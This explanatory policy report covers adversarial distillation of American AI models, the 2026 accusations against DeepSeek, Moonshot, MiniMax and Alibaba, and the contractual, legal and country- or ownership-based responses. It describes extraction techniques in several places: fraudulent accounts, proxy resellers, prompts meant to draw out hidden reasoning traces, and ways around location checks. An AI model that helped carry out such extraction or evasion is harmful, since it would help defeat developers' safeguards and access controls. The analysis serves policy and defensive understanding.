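# Government and industry policy responses to adversarial distillation

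## Distillation and the points at which policy can act on it

Adversarial distillation is the large-scale collection of an AI model's outputs, without the owner's permission and usually by deception, to train a rival model. In February 2026 three American developers, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, reported such campaigns against their models, and two of them named Chinese companies as responsible. The US government has since taken up the complaint. The responses range from clauses in customer contracts to proposed sanctions, and they interfere with distillation at different steps.

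### Teacher and student

Distillation itself is an ordinary technique. A developer takes the outputs of one model, the teacher, and uses them to train another, the student, which is normally smaller or weaker. Google researchers developed the original form in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. (Helen Toner is interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former member of OpenAI's board.)

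"Distillation" now has two meanings, and the difference affects what a rival can take. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. In the 2015 form, the student model learns to reproduce all of the teacher model's probabilities. If q(k) is the teacher's probability for token k and p(k) is the student's, training minimizes −Σ q(k) log p(k), summed over the vocabulary, at every position in the text. This sum is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

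Customers of a commercial model send requests through an API, the interface that connects their software to the model, and get back text rather than the full set of those probabilities. In *Lecture 7* of his course on training language models, Nathan Lambert shows that the sum then shrinks to a single term, −log p(k), for the one token the teacher wrote. Suppose that, partway through a sentence about taking tablets, the teacher gives "food" a probability of 70 percent and "water" 25 percent, and writes "food". A student trained on the probabilities learns both figures, while one trained on the text learns only that the teacher wrote "food". People today usually use "distillation" to mean this cruder, text-based form, which is also the form at issue in the dispute with China.

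### What a collector takes

Answers are the simplest thing to collect. The collector gathers prompts, sends them to the teacher, saves the replies, and trains the student to give the same replies to the same prompts, which developers call supervised fine-tuning. By Lambert's figures, public datasets of this kind grew from 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens in 2023 (Stanford Alpaca) to 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens in 2025 (OpenThoughts 3).

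Reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer, are more useful for distillation than answers alone because they also show the student model how to reach an answer. Developers therefore tend to hide or summarize them, and collectors try to recover them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that told Google's Gemini model to keep its "thinking content" in the user's language, apparently to make it print its full reasoning. Google says its systems recognized the campaign in real time and protected the traces. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek instead asked Anthropic's model Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. The resulting reconstruction may differ from the trace Claude would have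 produced, but it can still serve as training data.

Collectors can also have the teacher grade the student's work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, so something has to decide which attempts succeeded. A short program can check a sum, but *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that it takes a strong model to judge whether an entire codebase has been translated into another programming language without breaking. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Claude this way, with written scoring rubrics. Lambert doubts that it helped much. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he argues that graders in reinforcement learning are messy, that the strongest models cost too much for the job, and that the number of samples Anthropic reported was very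 small.

Toner stresses that distillation cannot yield a frontier model's parameters, which a thief would need to steal the model outright. For today's leading models, the parameter file probably runs to several terabytes. The collector must already have a capable model of its own. Lambert says that after fine-tuning on the teacher's text, the student still needs a long stretch of filtering and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning depends on attempts that the student generates itself, and generating them takes most of the computing power. The best teacher is often a smaller and less obvious model than the current leader.

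### Where ordinary use ends

Developers routinely distill their own models. Google distills its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and the image-generation company Black Forest Labs made smaller open-weight versions (which anyone can download and run) of its premium model. OpenAI and Google also offer customers tools for distillation. Academics distill commercial models in their research, and Toner says the field largely accepts this so long as the result does not compete with the original model's owner.

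A training run on stolen outputs looks the same as one on licensed outputs, so a definition has to rely on whether the owner gave permission, whether the collector lied to get access, and how much it took. Existing definitions weight these factors differently. Google Threat Intelligence Group relies on permission alone, and its list of offenders includes researchers and private companies from around the world. CNAS requires unauthorized access, scale, and a beneficiary tied to a foreign adversary, which excludes an American startup that does the same thing. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, counts extraction as an attack if it gets around access controls, uses fraudulent credentials, or breaches terms that forbid training on the outputs.

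Because the bill's definition uses "or", a customer who opens an account under their own name and then trains a model in violation of the terms of service meets it, even without deception and at any scale. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank that generally supports the bill, objects that the definition relies too heavily on terms of service, which companies write themselves.

Telling the two kinds of use apart is even harder in practice, because a single request contains almost no evidence of its purpose. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Thousands of real customers might send something similar. The prompt becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill. The House bill likewise allows investigators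 to infer purpose from volume, coordination and timing.

### The February 2026 disclosures

Suspicion began in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model. OpenAI and Microsoft both claimed soon afterwards that DeepSeek had trained it partly on ChatGPT, as FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) recounts. Fuller accusations followed a year later, within two weeks of each other.

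On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House committee on competition with China. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers and said it had detected new methods for evading its defenses. OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that masked where the requests came from, and had written code to collect outputs automatically. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report The News carried. Google published its findings the same day and named no company.

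Anthropic followed on February 23 with the most detailed report. It described three campaigns that together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and produced over 16 million exchanges, each made up of one request and its answer.

| Company | Exchanges | What the campaign sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading by rubric, censorship-safe answers to political questions |
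| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Use of tools and computers, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by autonomous agents, use of tools |

MiniMax accounts for nearly four fifths of the traffic in the table, and the best-known company for about 1 percent. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The total across all campaigns averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which helps explain why a collector would use so many accounts. The collectors got the accounts through proxy services that resell access.

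These figures come from the accusers themselves. Anthropic said it based its attributions on network addresses, request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies, but it did not publish the underlying logs. Larger claims have followed. Anthropic later accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

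### What the outputs cost

A rough calculation shows why price alone does not protect a model. Assume that each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens of output and that the collector paid $15 per million output tokens, with nothing for the text of the prompts:

16 million × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens

32,000 million tokens × $15 per million = $480,000

The weak point in this estimate is the figure of 2,000 tokens per exchange, because coding agents produce long exchanges. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects), Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, for a total of 150 to 400 billion. At the same price, that would cost $2.25 million to $6 million. This probably overestimates the bill, since part of a long exchange is input, which developers usually sell for less. Even the top of the range is small beside the tens or hundreds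 of millions of dollars that Toner gives as the cost of creating a frontier model. The comparison slightly understates the cost of distillation, however, because the collector must also find good prompts, filter the replies and pay for its own training.

The same arithmetic can check claims about scale. CNAS cites an estimate that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens in the supervised fine-tuning of R1, and says that the extracted volume, even divided among the three companies, would exceed this "by orders of magnitude". An equal three-way split of Lambert's total would be about 8 to 21 times the R1 figure. But the actual split was far from equal, and DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens on Lambert's assumptions, less than the R1 dataset. MiniMax's volume was large compared with the fine-tuning set of about 20 billion tokens used for Olmo 3, an open model that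 Lambert helped to build.

### Why developers object

Anthropic's first argument for action is that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the protections that stop people from using Claude for bioweapons or cyberattacks. In an April White House memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, went further and wrote that distillation lets foreign actors deliberately strip out security protocols, ASIS International reported. It is plausible that safeguards would be lost, since a developer who collects only answers to coding requests will gather few refusals for the new model to imitate. But Anthropic offered no test of the models it named, and a distilled model's safeguards also depend on what its own developer trains into it.

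Anthropic also argues that distillation undermines export controls, the US rules that limit China's access to advanced chips, by letting Chinese companies close a gap that the controls are meant to preserve. At the same time, it argues that distillation strengthens the case for the controls, because extraction on this scale requires advanced chips. Both arguments can be true, but how far they hold depends on how much of China's progress distillation explains, which Toner considers unclear from public information. Lambert describes how a company short of chips can rent someone else's computing power by paying for API calls.

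Developers also worry that cheaper copies will draw away customers and undercut their prices, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models*. In these disclosures, no developer has given a figure for the loss.

### From access to use

A collector has to get access to the teacher model, collect its outputs, train a student model on them, release the student and find people to use it. Someone can intervene at each of these steps.

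| Link | Measures that act on it | Who applies them |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Contract terms, country and ownership bans, identity checks, action against resellers | Developers, cloud platforms, law enforcement |
| Collection | Detection of suspicious patterns, hiding of reasoning traces, sharing of threat indicators | Developers and cloud platforms, with help from agencies |
| Training | Export controls on chips | Commerce Department |
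| Release | Public lists of offenders, trade restrictions, sanctions | Congress and federal agencies |
| Use | Limits on buying, hosting or running the model | Governments, cloud platforms, customers |

Developers have the most control at the first link. They can refuse a customer for almost any reason. Anthropic, for example, does not sell access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Developers could also stop selling API access and keep their best models inside their own products. Lambert raises this option on Interconnects but thinks no leading company will risk it. Contract terms fit awkwardly in the table because a customer accepts them on signing up, but the breach that matters most, training on the outputs, happens later and where the developer cannot see it.

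During collection, the collector can disguise its identity and location, but its prompts still have to reach the model. The model's operator can therefore look for patterns in the prompts and share threat indicators, such as network addresses or payment details, that help other companies recognize the same actor. Google says it also has defenses that can make its outputs less useful for training a student model. These measures miss outputs collected without an account, for instance from text that other users have published.

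Once the outputs are on the collector's servers, the American developer can no longer control them. The government still has some influence over training through the supply of chips, since CNAS reasons that limited computing power restricts how much distilled material a company can train on. This influence is indirect and affects all of a company's training, whether or not it uses distilled material.

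No US agency can stop a Chinese company from releasing a model in China, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. Other developers can then distill from the student model without using the American original. Measures at this point therefore rely on deterring the company. The House bill would create a public list of those responsible and authorize sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Sanctions can also target resellers, so they can act at more than one stage of distillation.

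Part of the chain returns to American jurisdiction when people use the resulting models. The cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to the leading American models and also host open-weight models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot.

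## Contract clauses that forbid training on a model's outputs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all contractually forbid customers from using their models' outputs to train rival models. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported that Anthropic's accusations of February 2026 included a violation of its terms of service. A developer can close the account of a customer who breaks such a term, but it is much less certain to win money or a court order, especially against a company in China.

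### What customers promise

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, bar customers from accessing its models to build a competing product or service, which includes training competing AI models. The services agreement that OpenAI issued in May 2025 covers a narrower act, the use of output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's own products. Google's wording in the table dates from 2024, when Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, compared the terms of eight AI providers. (Peter Henderson is a computer scientist at Princeton and Mark Lemley a law professor at Stanford.)

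| Terms | Ban on training | Related restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | No access in order to build a competing product or train competing models | No unapproved resale, no reverse engineering, no helping a third party do any of this |
| OpenAI, May 2025 | No use of output to develop competing AI models, apart from permitted exceptions | No extraction of data outside permitted channels, no trade in API keys, no evasion of rate limits |
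| Google Gemini API, May 2024 | No use of the service to develop competing models | No attempts to extract or replicate the underlying model |

In 2024, Microsoft's terms for Copilot went further and forbade using the service's data to create, train or improve any other AI service, competing or not. But the word "compete" may not narrow the other companies' clauses much, because they sell general-purpose models and almost any language model could take some of their business.

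OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) allowed a customer to use outputs to train a model that classifies or organizes data, provided the customer kept that model in-house, and to fine-tune OpenAI's own models. For example, a retailer could have GPT label its support tickets and train a small sorting model on the labels. The 2025 agreement replaced this list of permitted uses with a defined term, "Permitted Exception".

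These clauses bind the customer, who is also responsible for what its end users do under the account. OpenAI's European terms for individual users contain the same ban on using outputs to build competing models, according to *No Use of Output to Compete with OpenAI*, a record from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such terms.

The immediate penalty for breaking OpenAI's or Anthropic's restrictions is loss of service. Anthropic may suspend a customer as soon as it "reasonably believes" that the customer is breaking them, a far lower standard than proof in court. OpenAI can also suspend a customer that violates its agreement, without notice if necessary. Neither company sets a fixed sum that a customer must pay for a breach.

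Both companies also give customers ownership of the outputs, so a customer owns an answer from Claude but has promised not to use it to train a competing model. Much of the legal argument comes from that combination.

### Licenses for open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models have used similar clauses, though some have since dropped them. Meta's July 2023 license for Llama 2 prohibited using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model. A year later, with Llama 3.1, Meta lifted the ban and asked instead that developers begin the name of any derivative model with "Llama". Henderson and Lemley recorded in 2024 that Stability AI still barred the use of outputs from its Stable Diffusion 3 Medium image model to build other foundational models.

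The best-known Chinese open-weight models came with fewer conditions. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and sell the material if they keep the copyright notice. Its release notes expressly allowed people to distill R1 into other language models. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, it required any company whose product has more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K2" in the product. The requirement also applies to derivative works. It is unclear whether a student model trained only on K2's answers would count as one, but Moonshot does not forbid the training in either case.

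Restrictive licenses for open-weight models are probably harder to enforce than terms for an API. The developer can't cut off a violator by closing an account, because the user already has the file. Copyright may not help either. An open-source license grants permission to copy something that copyright protects, and someone who breaks its conditions loses that permission and becomes an infringer. Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects a model's parameters, because an automated training process produces them and no human chooses the individual numbers. If they are right, a user needs no permission and has nothing to lose by ignoring the conditions. People also re-upload models with the license altered or missing. In 2023, Meta sent takedown notices to sites hosting unofficial copies of the original Llama, but gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients contested the notices.

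### From a broken promise to a remedy

To enforce an API clause, a developer would first have to show that a contract exists, which is usually easy. Most US courts hold that people accept a website's terms if they had reasonable notice of them and went on to use the service, and Anthropic requires customers to accept its terms before they can open an account. Proving who accepted the terms is harder. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* points out that layers of accounts, intermediaries and cross-border companies make it hard to tie the agreement to the company that ends up with the data. Anthropic does not sell to Chinese companies, so an account will rarely be in the name of a Chinese AI company. A company is generally bound by what its agents sign on its behalf, but the developer would have to prove the connection, with evidence like the metadata that Anthropic cited against Moonshot.

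The evidence needed to prove a breach depends on the clause's wording. OpenAI's main clause concerns the use of output to develop a model, which happens on the collector's own computers. Anthropic's clause concerns the purpose of access and covers attempts, so Anthropic could in principle win without showing that any training took place, though it would still need to prove the purpose. OpenAI's lesser restrictions may be more useful in practice, because OpenAI can use its own logs to show that a customer evaded rate limits or shared a login. Either company might do better to sue over how the collector obtained the outputs than over the training.

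Damages are a weak point, partly because of how developers drafted their own terms. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits, which is the loss a developer would most want to recover, and limit liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Under that cap, the collectors in Anthropic's report would owe at most roughly what they had already paid, or about $480,000 to $6 million at list prices. If an arbitrator treated each of the 24,000 accounts as a separate customer, the cap would average $20 to $250 per account.

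The cap does not always apply. Anthropic applies it only as far as the law permits, and section 1668 of California's Civil Code voids contract terms that exempt people from responsibility for their own fraud. OpenAI's 2025 agreement is more favorable to the company. A customer that breaks the restrictions can owe lost profits, and the 12-month limit does not apply in cases of gross negligence or willful misconduct. A customer that used a network of fake accounts would struggle to argue that its misconduct was not willful. But OpenAI would still have to quantify its losses, and a rival's model might improve for several reasons other than distillation.

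The last step is to collect from a defendant in China. Sarah Tishler, a commercial litigator, told the New York Times that addressing the conduct through a US court would be "very challenging" because so much of it happens abroad, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. Both companies, however, require arbitration for most disputes. Anthropic's terms send customers outside Europe to a single arbitrator in San Francisco, though they also allow requests for an injunction. Arbitration may help a little, because China has joined the New York Convention, the treaty under which national courts enforce foreign arbitral awards, while the United States and China have no equivalent treaty for court judgments. But an award can be enforced only against the party it names, which may be a reseller with no assets or a person who does not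 exist.

### Henderson and Lemley's objection

Henderson and Lemley think that the clause itself will often be invalid, and their argument begins with copyright. The US Copyright Office protects only works with a human author, and in its view a person who only writes a prompt does not control the output closely enough to be its author. The Office repeated this position in January 2025, as TechInformed noted in its coverage of the distillation dispute. The user might own some creative part of a prompt, but the company that runs the model has no plausible claim to the output. The contracts reflect this by assigning to the customer only whatever rights the company has, "if any".

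A developer without copyright in its model's outputs has to rely on its contract, and contract law in the United States is state law. The federal Copyright Act overrides, or "preempts", state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. It can do so even when the material has no copyright protection, because Congress left facts and ideas unprotected so that the public could use them. Henderson and Lemley argue that a ban on training with outputs would recreate by contract a right to control copying that federal law withholds.

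Courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract that restricts copying. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a license that came with a database of uncopyrightable material. It reasoned that the two kinds of rights are not equivalent, because a contract binds only the people who agree to it, while copyright binds everyone. Many courts have followed that decision. The federal appeals court in New York took the opposite approach in 2022, when the lyrics website Genius accused Google of breaching its terms of service by taking its transcriptions of songs whose copyright belonged to others. The court rejected the claim as an attempt to control reproduction. Henderson and Lemley consider those facts almost identical to distillation.

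Anthropic's contract selects California law, and it is unclear whether courts there follow the *ProCD* approach. Henderson and Lemley say only that the region's federal appeals court "perhaps" rejects it. In May 2024 William Alsup, a federal trial judge in California, ruled against the social media company X in its suit over a data firm's scraping of public posts. He found that X's claims would obstruct the purposes of copyright law because X did not own its users' posts, its terms left no room for fair use, and it was trying to restrict access to material that Congress had meant to leave open. Henderson and Lemley argue that a clause forbidding training on a model's outputs fails for the same reasons.

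Clauses that forbid training on a model's outputs also raise an objection under competition law. A company may usually refuse to deal with a rival, but courts are more suspicious when it deals only with customers that agree not to compete. In March 2024, one court let a case go forward over claims that LinkedIn gave better access to its data to companies that signed noncompetition agreements. This objection has less force for a buyer that Anthropic would have refused altogether than for an ordinary customer.

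The developers' own conduct might also count against them. They trained their models on other people's writing, often without permission, and have defended this as fair use. Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown, compared this practice to distillation in KUNC's *Allegations of AI distillation spark debate about IP theft* (2026). Fortune (2026) discussed Anthropic's complaint alongside the $1.5 billion the company paid to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated books. Henderson and Lemley suggest that companies that rely on scraping may prefer not to sue, since a win could help website owners enforce their own terms against AI developers.

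### How strong the objection is

The cases that Henderson and Lemley rely on differ from distillation because X and Genius were trying to control material on pages that anyone could open, while a distiller has to register, accept terms and usually pay. Judge Alsup said that he was not concerned with an arm's-length contract between two sophisticated parties. A large purchase of API access negotiated by an AI laboratory might fit that description, but standard terms that a company clicked through fit it less clearly. Henderson and Lemley also acknowledge that courts are less likely to find preemption where a contract includes a promise to pay. But that reasoning works best when the developer is suing over an unpaid bill, and distillers may well have paid for their access.

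Developers could also argue that their clauses restrict only the purpose for which outputs are used. Anthropic's customers can copy Claude's answers freely as long as they do not use them to build a competitor. Henderson and Lemley accept this kind of argument for terms that prohibit harmful uses, such as impersonating a real person, because those terms protect interests unrelated to copyright. They would not extend it to restrictions on competition. This distinction is partly a judgment about which restrictions deserve enforcement, and a court that followed *ProCD* would probably not make it.

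Arbitration complicates that prediction too. An arbitrator's decision sets no precedent, so Anthropic could pursue one customer without much risk of weakening its terms against other customers. A win would also do little to settle whether the clauses are valid.

Henderson and Lemley do not want courts to uphold the clauses, because they worry that private bans on competition discourage good-faith research and entrench the companies that wrote them. They would instead have legislatures decide by statute which uses of AI are harmful, and have developers put more effort into technical defenses. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, shares much of this concern and opposes any new property right in outputs, but is more hopeful about legal action against the deception that accompanies distillation.

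### Trade secrets, computer fraud and ordinary fraud

Trade secret law can reach people who never agreed to a contract, but it protects only information that is kept secret. Anyone with an account can get ordinary answers from a model, and the law allows people to learn how a product works by studying it. The nearest precedent Sokhansanj finds is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which an appeals court allowed a claim over mass scraping of online insurance quotes. Each quote was public, but the defendants had allegedly taken enough of them to rebuild a valuable part of a private database. A developer could make a similar argument about millions of its model's answers. Sokhansanj is not persuaded, because Compulife had an actual database behind its quotes and also alleged that the defendants had copied its code.

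A developer would have a better case against a collector that used deceptive prompts to extract a model's hidden reasoning traces, because the developer had tried to protect them. But Sokhansanj sees no evidence that anyone has extracted full traces.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, is more promising, but only in some circumstances. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not broken this law by searching, for a forbidden purpose, a database he was entitled to use. The Court reasoned that the law depends on whether people may enter a part of a computer system, not on why they do so. By that reasoning, a customer who uses a valid account to collect training data has broken a contract but has not committed a computer crime.

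The legal position may change once the developer has banned the customer. If Anthropic bans an account and the same people return under false names, they are evading a restriction on access itself. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who had entered other people's credentials to get into a public state website. Henderson and Lemley expected little from this law, but they wrote in 2024, more than a year before Anthropic disclosed the use of fraudulent accounts. Suspending an account could matter legally as well as practically, because it gives the developer a record that the customer knew its access had been revoked.

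In an ordinary fraud claim over the same lies, the developer would argue that the collector misstated its identity and that the developer would never have supplied the service had it known the truth. This claim is more likely to survive preemption than one based on the use of outputs, because copyright law does not concern lies about identity. It also does not depend on the training clause. But the developer must show that the lie caused it a loss, and a collector that paid the list price can reply that the developer received exactly what it charged.

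### Lawsuits so far

In late 2024, Henderson and Lemley wrote that no model developer had sought damages or an injunction under terms of this kind, although some had suspended accounts. There is little sign of change since. Sokhansanj's July 2026 survey of the law cites no suit by a leading developer against a company that distilled its model. The closest it comes is a recent case that included a trade secret claim over jailbreaking (using prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), which the parties settled before the court reached the merits. In *License to Distill*, the investment firm Variant has to imagine what Anthropic would plead. A developer may have brought a claim against a customer in arbitration, which can leave no public record.

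Distillation is also common enough to make a plaintiff cautious. In his case against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Elon Musk testified that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally do this to each other. A defendant could use such testimony to argue that developers enforce their terms selectively. Under Anthropic's contract, a delay in using a right does not waive it, which addresses part of that defense.

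A dispute over legal data gives some idea of what a workable case looks like. Fastcase, a legal publisher, sued the AI company Alexi in a Washington federal court on November 26, 2025, with claims that included breach of contract and theft of trade secrets. It had licensed its case-law database to Alexi for internal research, and it accused Alexi of using the data to become a direct competitor, according to Law360's *Legal Publisher Says AI Firm Made Improper Use Of Database*. Alexi replied that the agreement had never been meant to keep the data out of its generative AI product, and in December it asked the court to restore the earlier arrangement while the case continued, according to Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight*. Fastcase knew who its customer was, had an individual license with it, and faced an opponent that answered its letters. A developer pursuing a network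 of fake accounts would have none of these advantages.

### A buyer who never accepted the terms

Suppose a small software company opens a Claude account in its own name and pays its bills. It saves a million of Claude's answers to coding questions and sells them to an AI developer that has never had an account with Anthropic. The buyer trains a model on the answers.

Anthropic cannot sue the buyer for breach of contract, because the buyer made no promise. Some contract terms bind later owners of an item, but Henderson and Lemley explain that courts dislike such terms and that AI companies attach none to their outputs. Eric Hartford, who works on open models, concludes in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses* that the customer owns the output and can publish it under a permissive license, and that OpenAI's restrictions do not bind others who obtain the data.

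The seller is in a weaker position than the buyer, at least under Anthropic's terms. Henderson and Lemley thought in 2024 that a user who ran queries for someone else would often be within the rules, since AI companies did not generally restrict the sharing of outputs. Anthropic's current terms forbid customers from supporting a third party's attempt to train a competing model, which would cover a seller that knew what the data was for. OpenAI's 2025 agreement does not list a similar restriction. Its ban on training competing models applies to customers and their end users, not to someone who buys finished data.

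Anthropic assigns its rights in outputs only to customers who comply with its terms, so a customer that sells outputs in breach of those terms might not own them. But if nobody holds a copyright in the outputs, Anthropic has no rights in them to withhold, and the buyer can use them anyway.

Anthropic would be left with claims that do not require a contract with the buyer. It could allege that the buyer knowingly induced the seller to break its promise, but X made a similar claim in its scraping case, and Judge Alsup held that copyright law preempted it along with the rest. Trade secret law applies to someone who buys a secret knowing that the seller obtained it improperly, but ordinary answers from Claude are unlikely to qualify as secrets.

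The outcome could be different if the buyer had written the prompts and paid the seller to run them. The seller would then look like the buyer's agent, and Anthropic could argue that the buyer had accepted the terms through the seller. Variant describes arrangements that fall between these two versions, such as a routing service that resells access to Claude and keeps the transcripts, or a browser extension through which users sell their own conversations. Anthropic would need the correspondence between seller and buyer to know which version it faced, because its own logs would show only a customer asking many questions about code.

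## Country bans and corporate-ownership tests

Contract terms bind only account holders, and a developer can refuse to open an account. The simplest ground for refusal is the customer's country. Anthropic also refuses companies because of who owns them, wherever they operate.

### Lists of supported countries

OpenAI publishes a list of the countries and territories where customers may use its API. The list covers most of the world, including Singapore and Taiwan, but not mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Customers who use the API from an unlisted place, or offer access to people there, risk losing their accounts. Anthropic makes a similar list part of its commercial contract, so a customer breaches the contract if its own users are in an unsupported country.

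Providers have to infer where a customer is. They can look up the network address of each request in commercial databases that match blocks of addresses to countries. At sign-up, a provider can send a verification code to a phone and reject numbers with an unsupported country's dialing code. The first digits of a payment card identify the bank that issued it, and Anthropic tells customers to make sure the billing address matches the card's country of origin.

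A determined customer can pass all of these checks. Someone in Shanghai, for example, can send traffic through a rented server in Japan and pay with a foreign card. Google has acknowledged that sophisticated actors can get around geographic restrictions, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*, which summarizes a July 2026 Financial Times investigation.

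Anthropic has experimented with less obvious signals. *Anthropic拟全面封禁地下通道* (新智元, 2026) describes a check that the security researcher Adnane Khan found in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. If a user had set a custom forwarding address for API traffic, the program read the computer's time zone. When the zone matched certain regions, it altered the date sent with each request, replacing the hyphens with slashes and an apostrophe with a near-identical character. This was presumably meant to mark traffic passing through resellers, which hide the user's network address but normally forward the text. An Anthropic engineer confirmed the check, called it an experiment from March, and said the company was removing it. Users could have avoided it by changing their time zone setting.

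In July 2024, OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China, where the API was already unsupported. *China is spending billions to become an AI superpower* (2025), a New York Times article carried by The Star, reports that Chinese programmers "shrugged" and turned to open models, at first mostly Meta's. OpenAI later accused DeepSeek of distillation. The block may have made it harder to collect model outputs, but OpenAI has not published figures showing whether it reduced the amount collected.

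### Anthropic's ownership test

A Chinese company's office in Singapore can honestly pass a location check with a local address, phone number and payment card. *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind opened applied AI labs in Singapore and that Tencent increased its investment there.

In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the company's ban to organizations "whose ownership structures subject them to control" from places like China, regardless of where they operate. The ban covers any entity more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, so Anthropic no longer treats a Chinese company's Singapore office as a Singaporean customer. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel these companies to share data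 or cooperate with intelligence services, and that their subsidiaries could use Claude for distillation.

Anthropic's test is based on where the owner is headquartered, so it covers ByteDance's majority-owned subsidiaries everywhere because ByteDance is headquartered in Beijing. A test that traced every share to its final holder might not count ByteDance as Chinese, since the company has said that global investors own about 60 percent of it.

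The rule took effect immediately and also applied to customers who reach Claude through other companies' cloud platforms, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. An Anthropic executive put the lost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", as Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reported. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion at the time, so it could afford the loss, but a smaller developer might find it harder to give up a similar share of its sales.

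### Which other companies have followed

In Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, Nicholas Cook, a lawyer specializing in the AI industry, called Anthropic's rule the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major US AI company. 新智元 reported that ten months later Anthropic still described itself as the only frontier developer that expressly refused Chinese-owned subsidiaries.

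OpenAI and Google had not followed suit. Both confirmed in July 2026 that they supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of firms it accuses of ties to the Chinese military, but the sales were legal, according to *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026). Il Sole 24 Ore reported that US law restricted access to certain leading models but did not generally forbid selling AI software to listed companies.

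OpenAI said it allows certain Chinese-owned companies to use its models in countries where it can apply safeguards and watch for misuse. Google said its services are available in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation. A reasonable argument for this approach is that a customer that signs up under its own name is easier to monitor than one using fake accounts, and the developer knows whom to pursue if the customer breaks the contract. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former Biden administration official, disagrees and argues that companies based in China should not get the most advanced models from any country.

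Alibaba's case gives limited support to either side. OpenAI allowed Alibaba-affiliated users until June 2026, when it suspended their API access over suspected distillation. It could not recall any outputs they had already collected. Anthropic refused Alibaba access altogether, but that same month accused it of running about 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Alibaba did not comment on the allegations. Because OpenAI did not disclose the volume of the activity it suspected, nobody outside the companies can tell which policy allowed more distillation.

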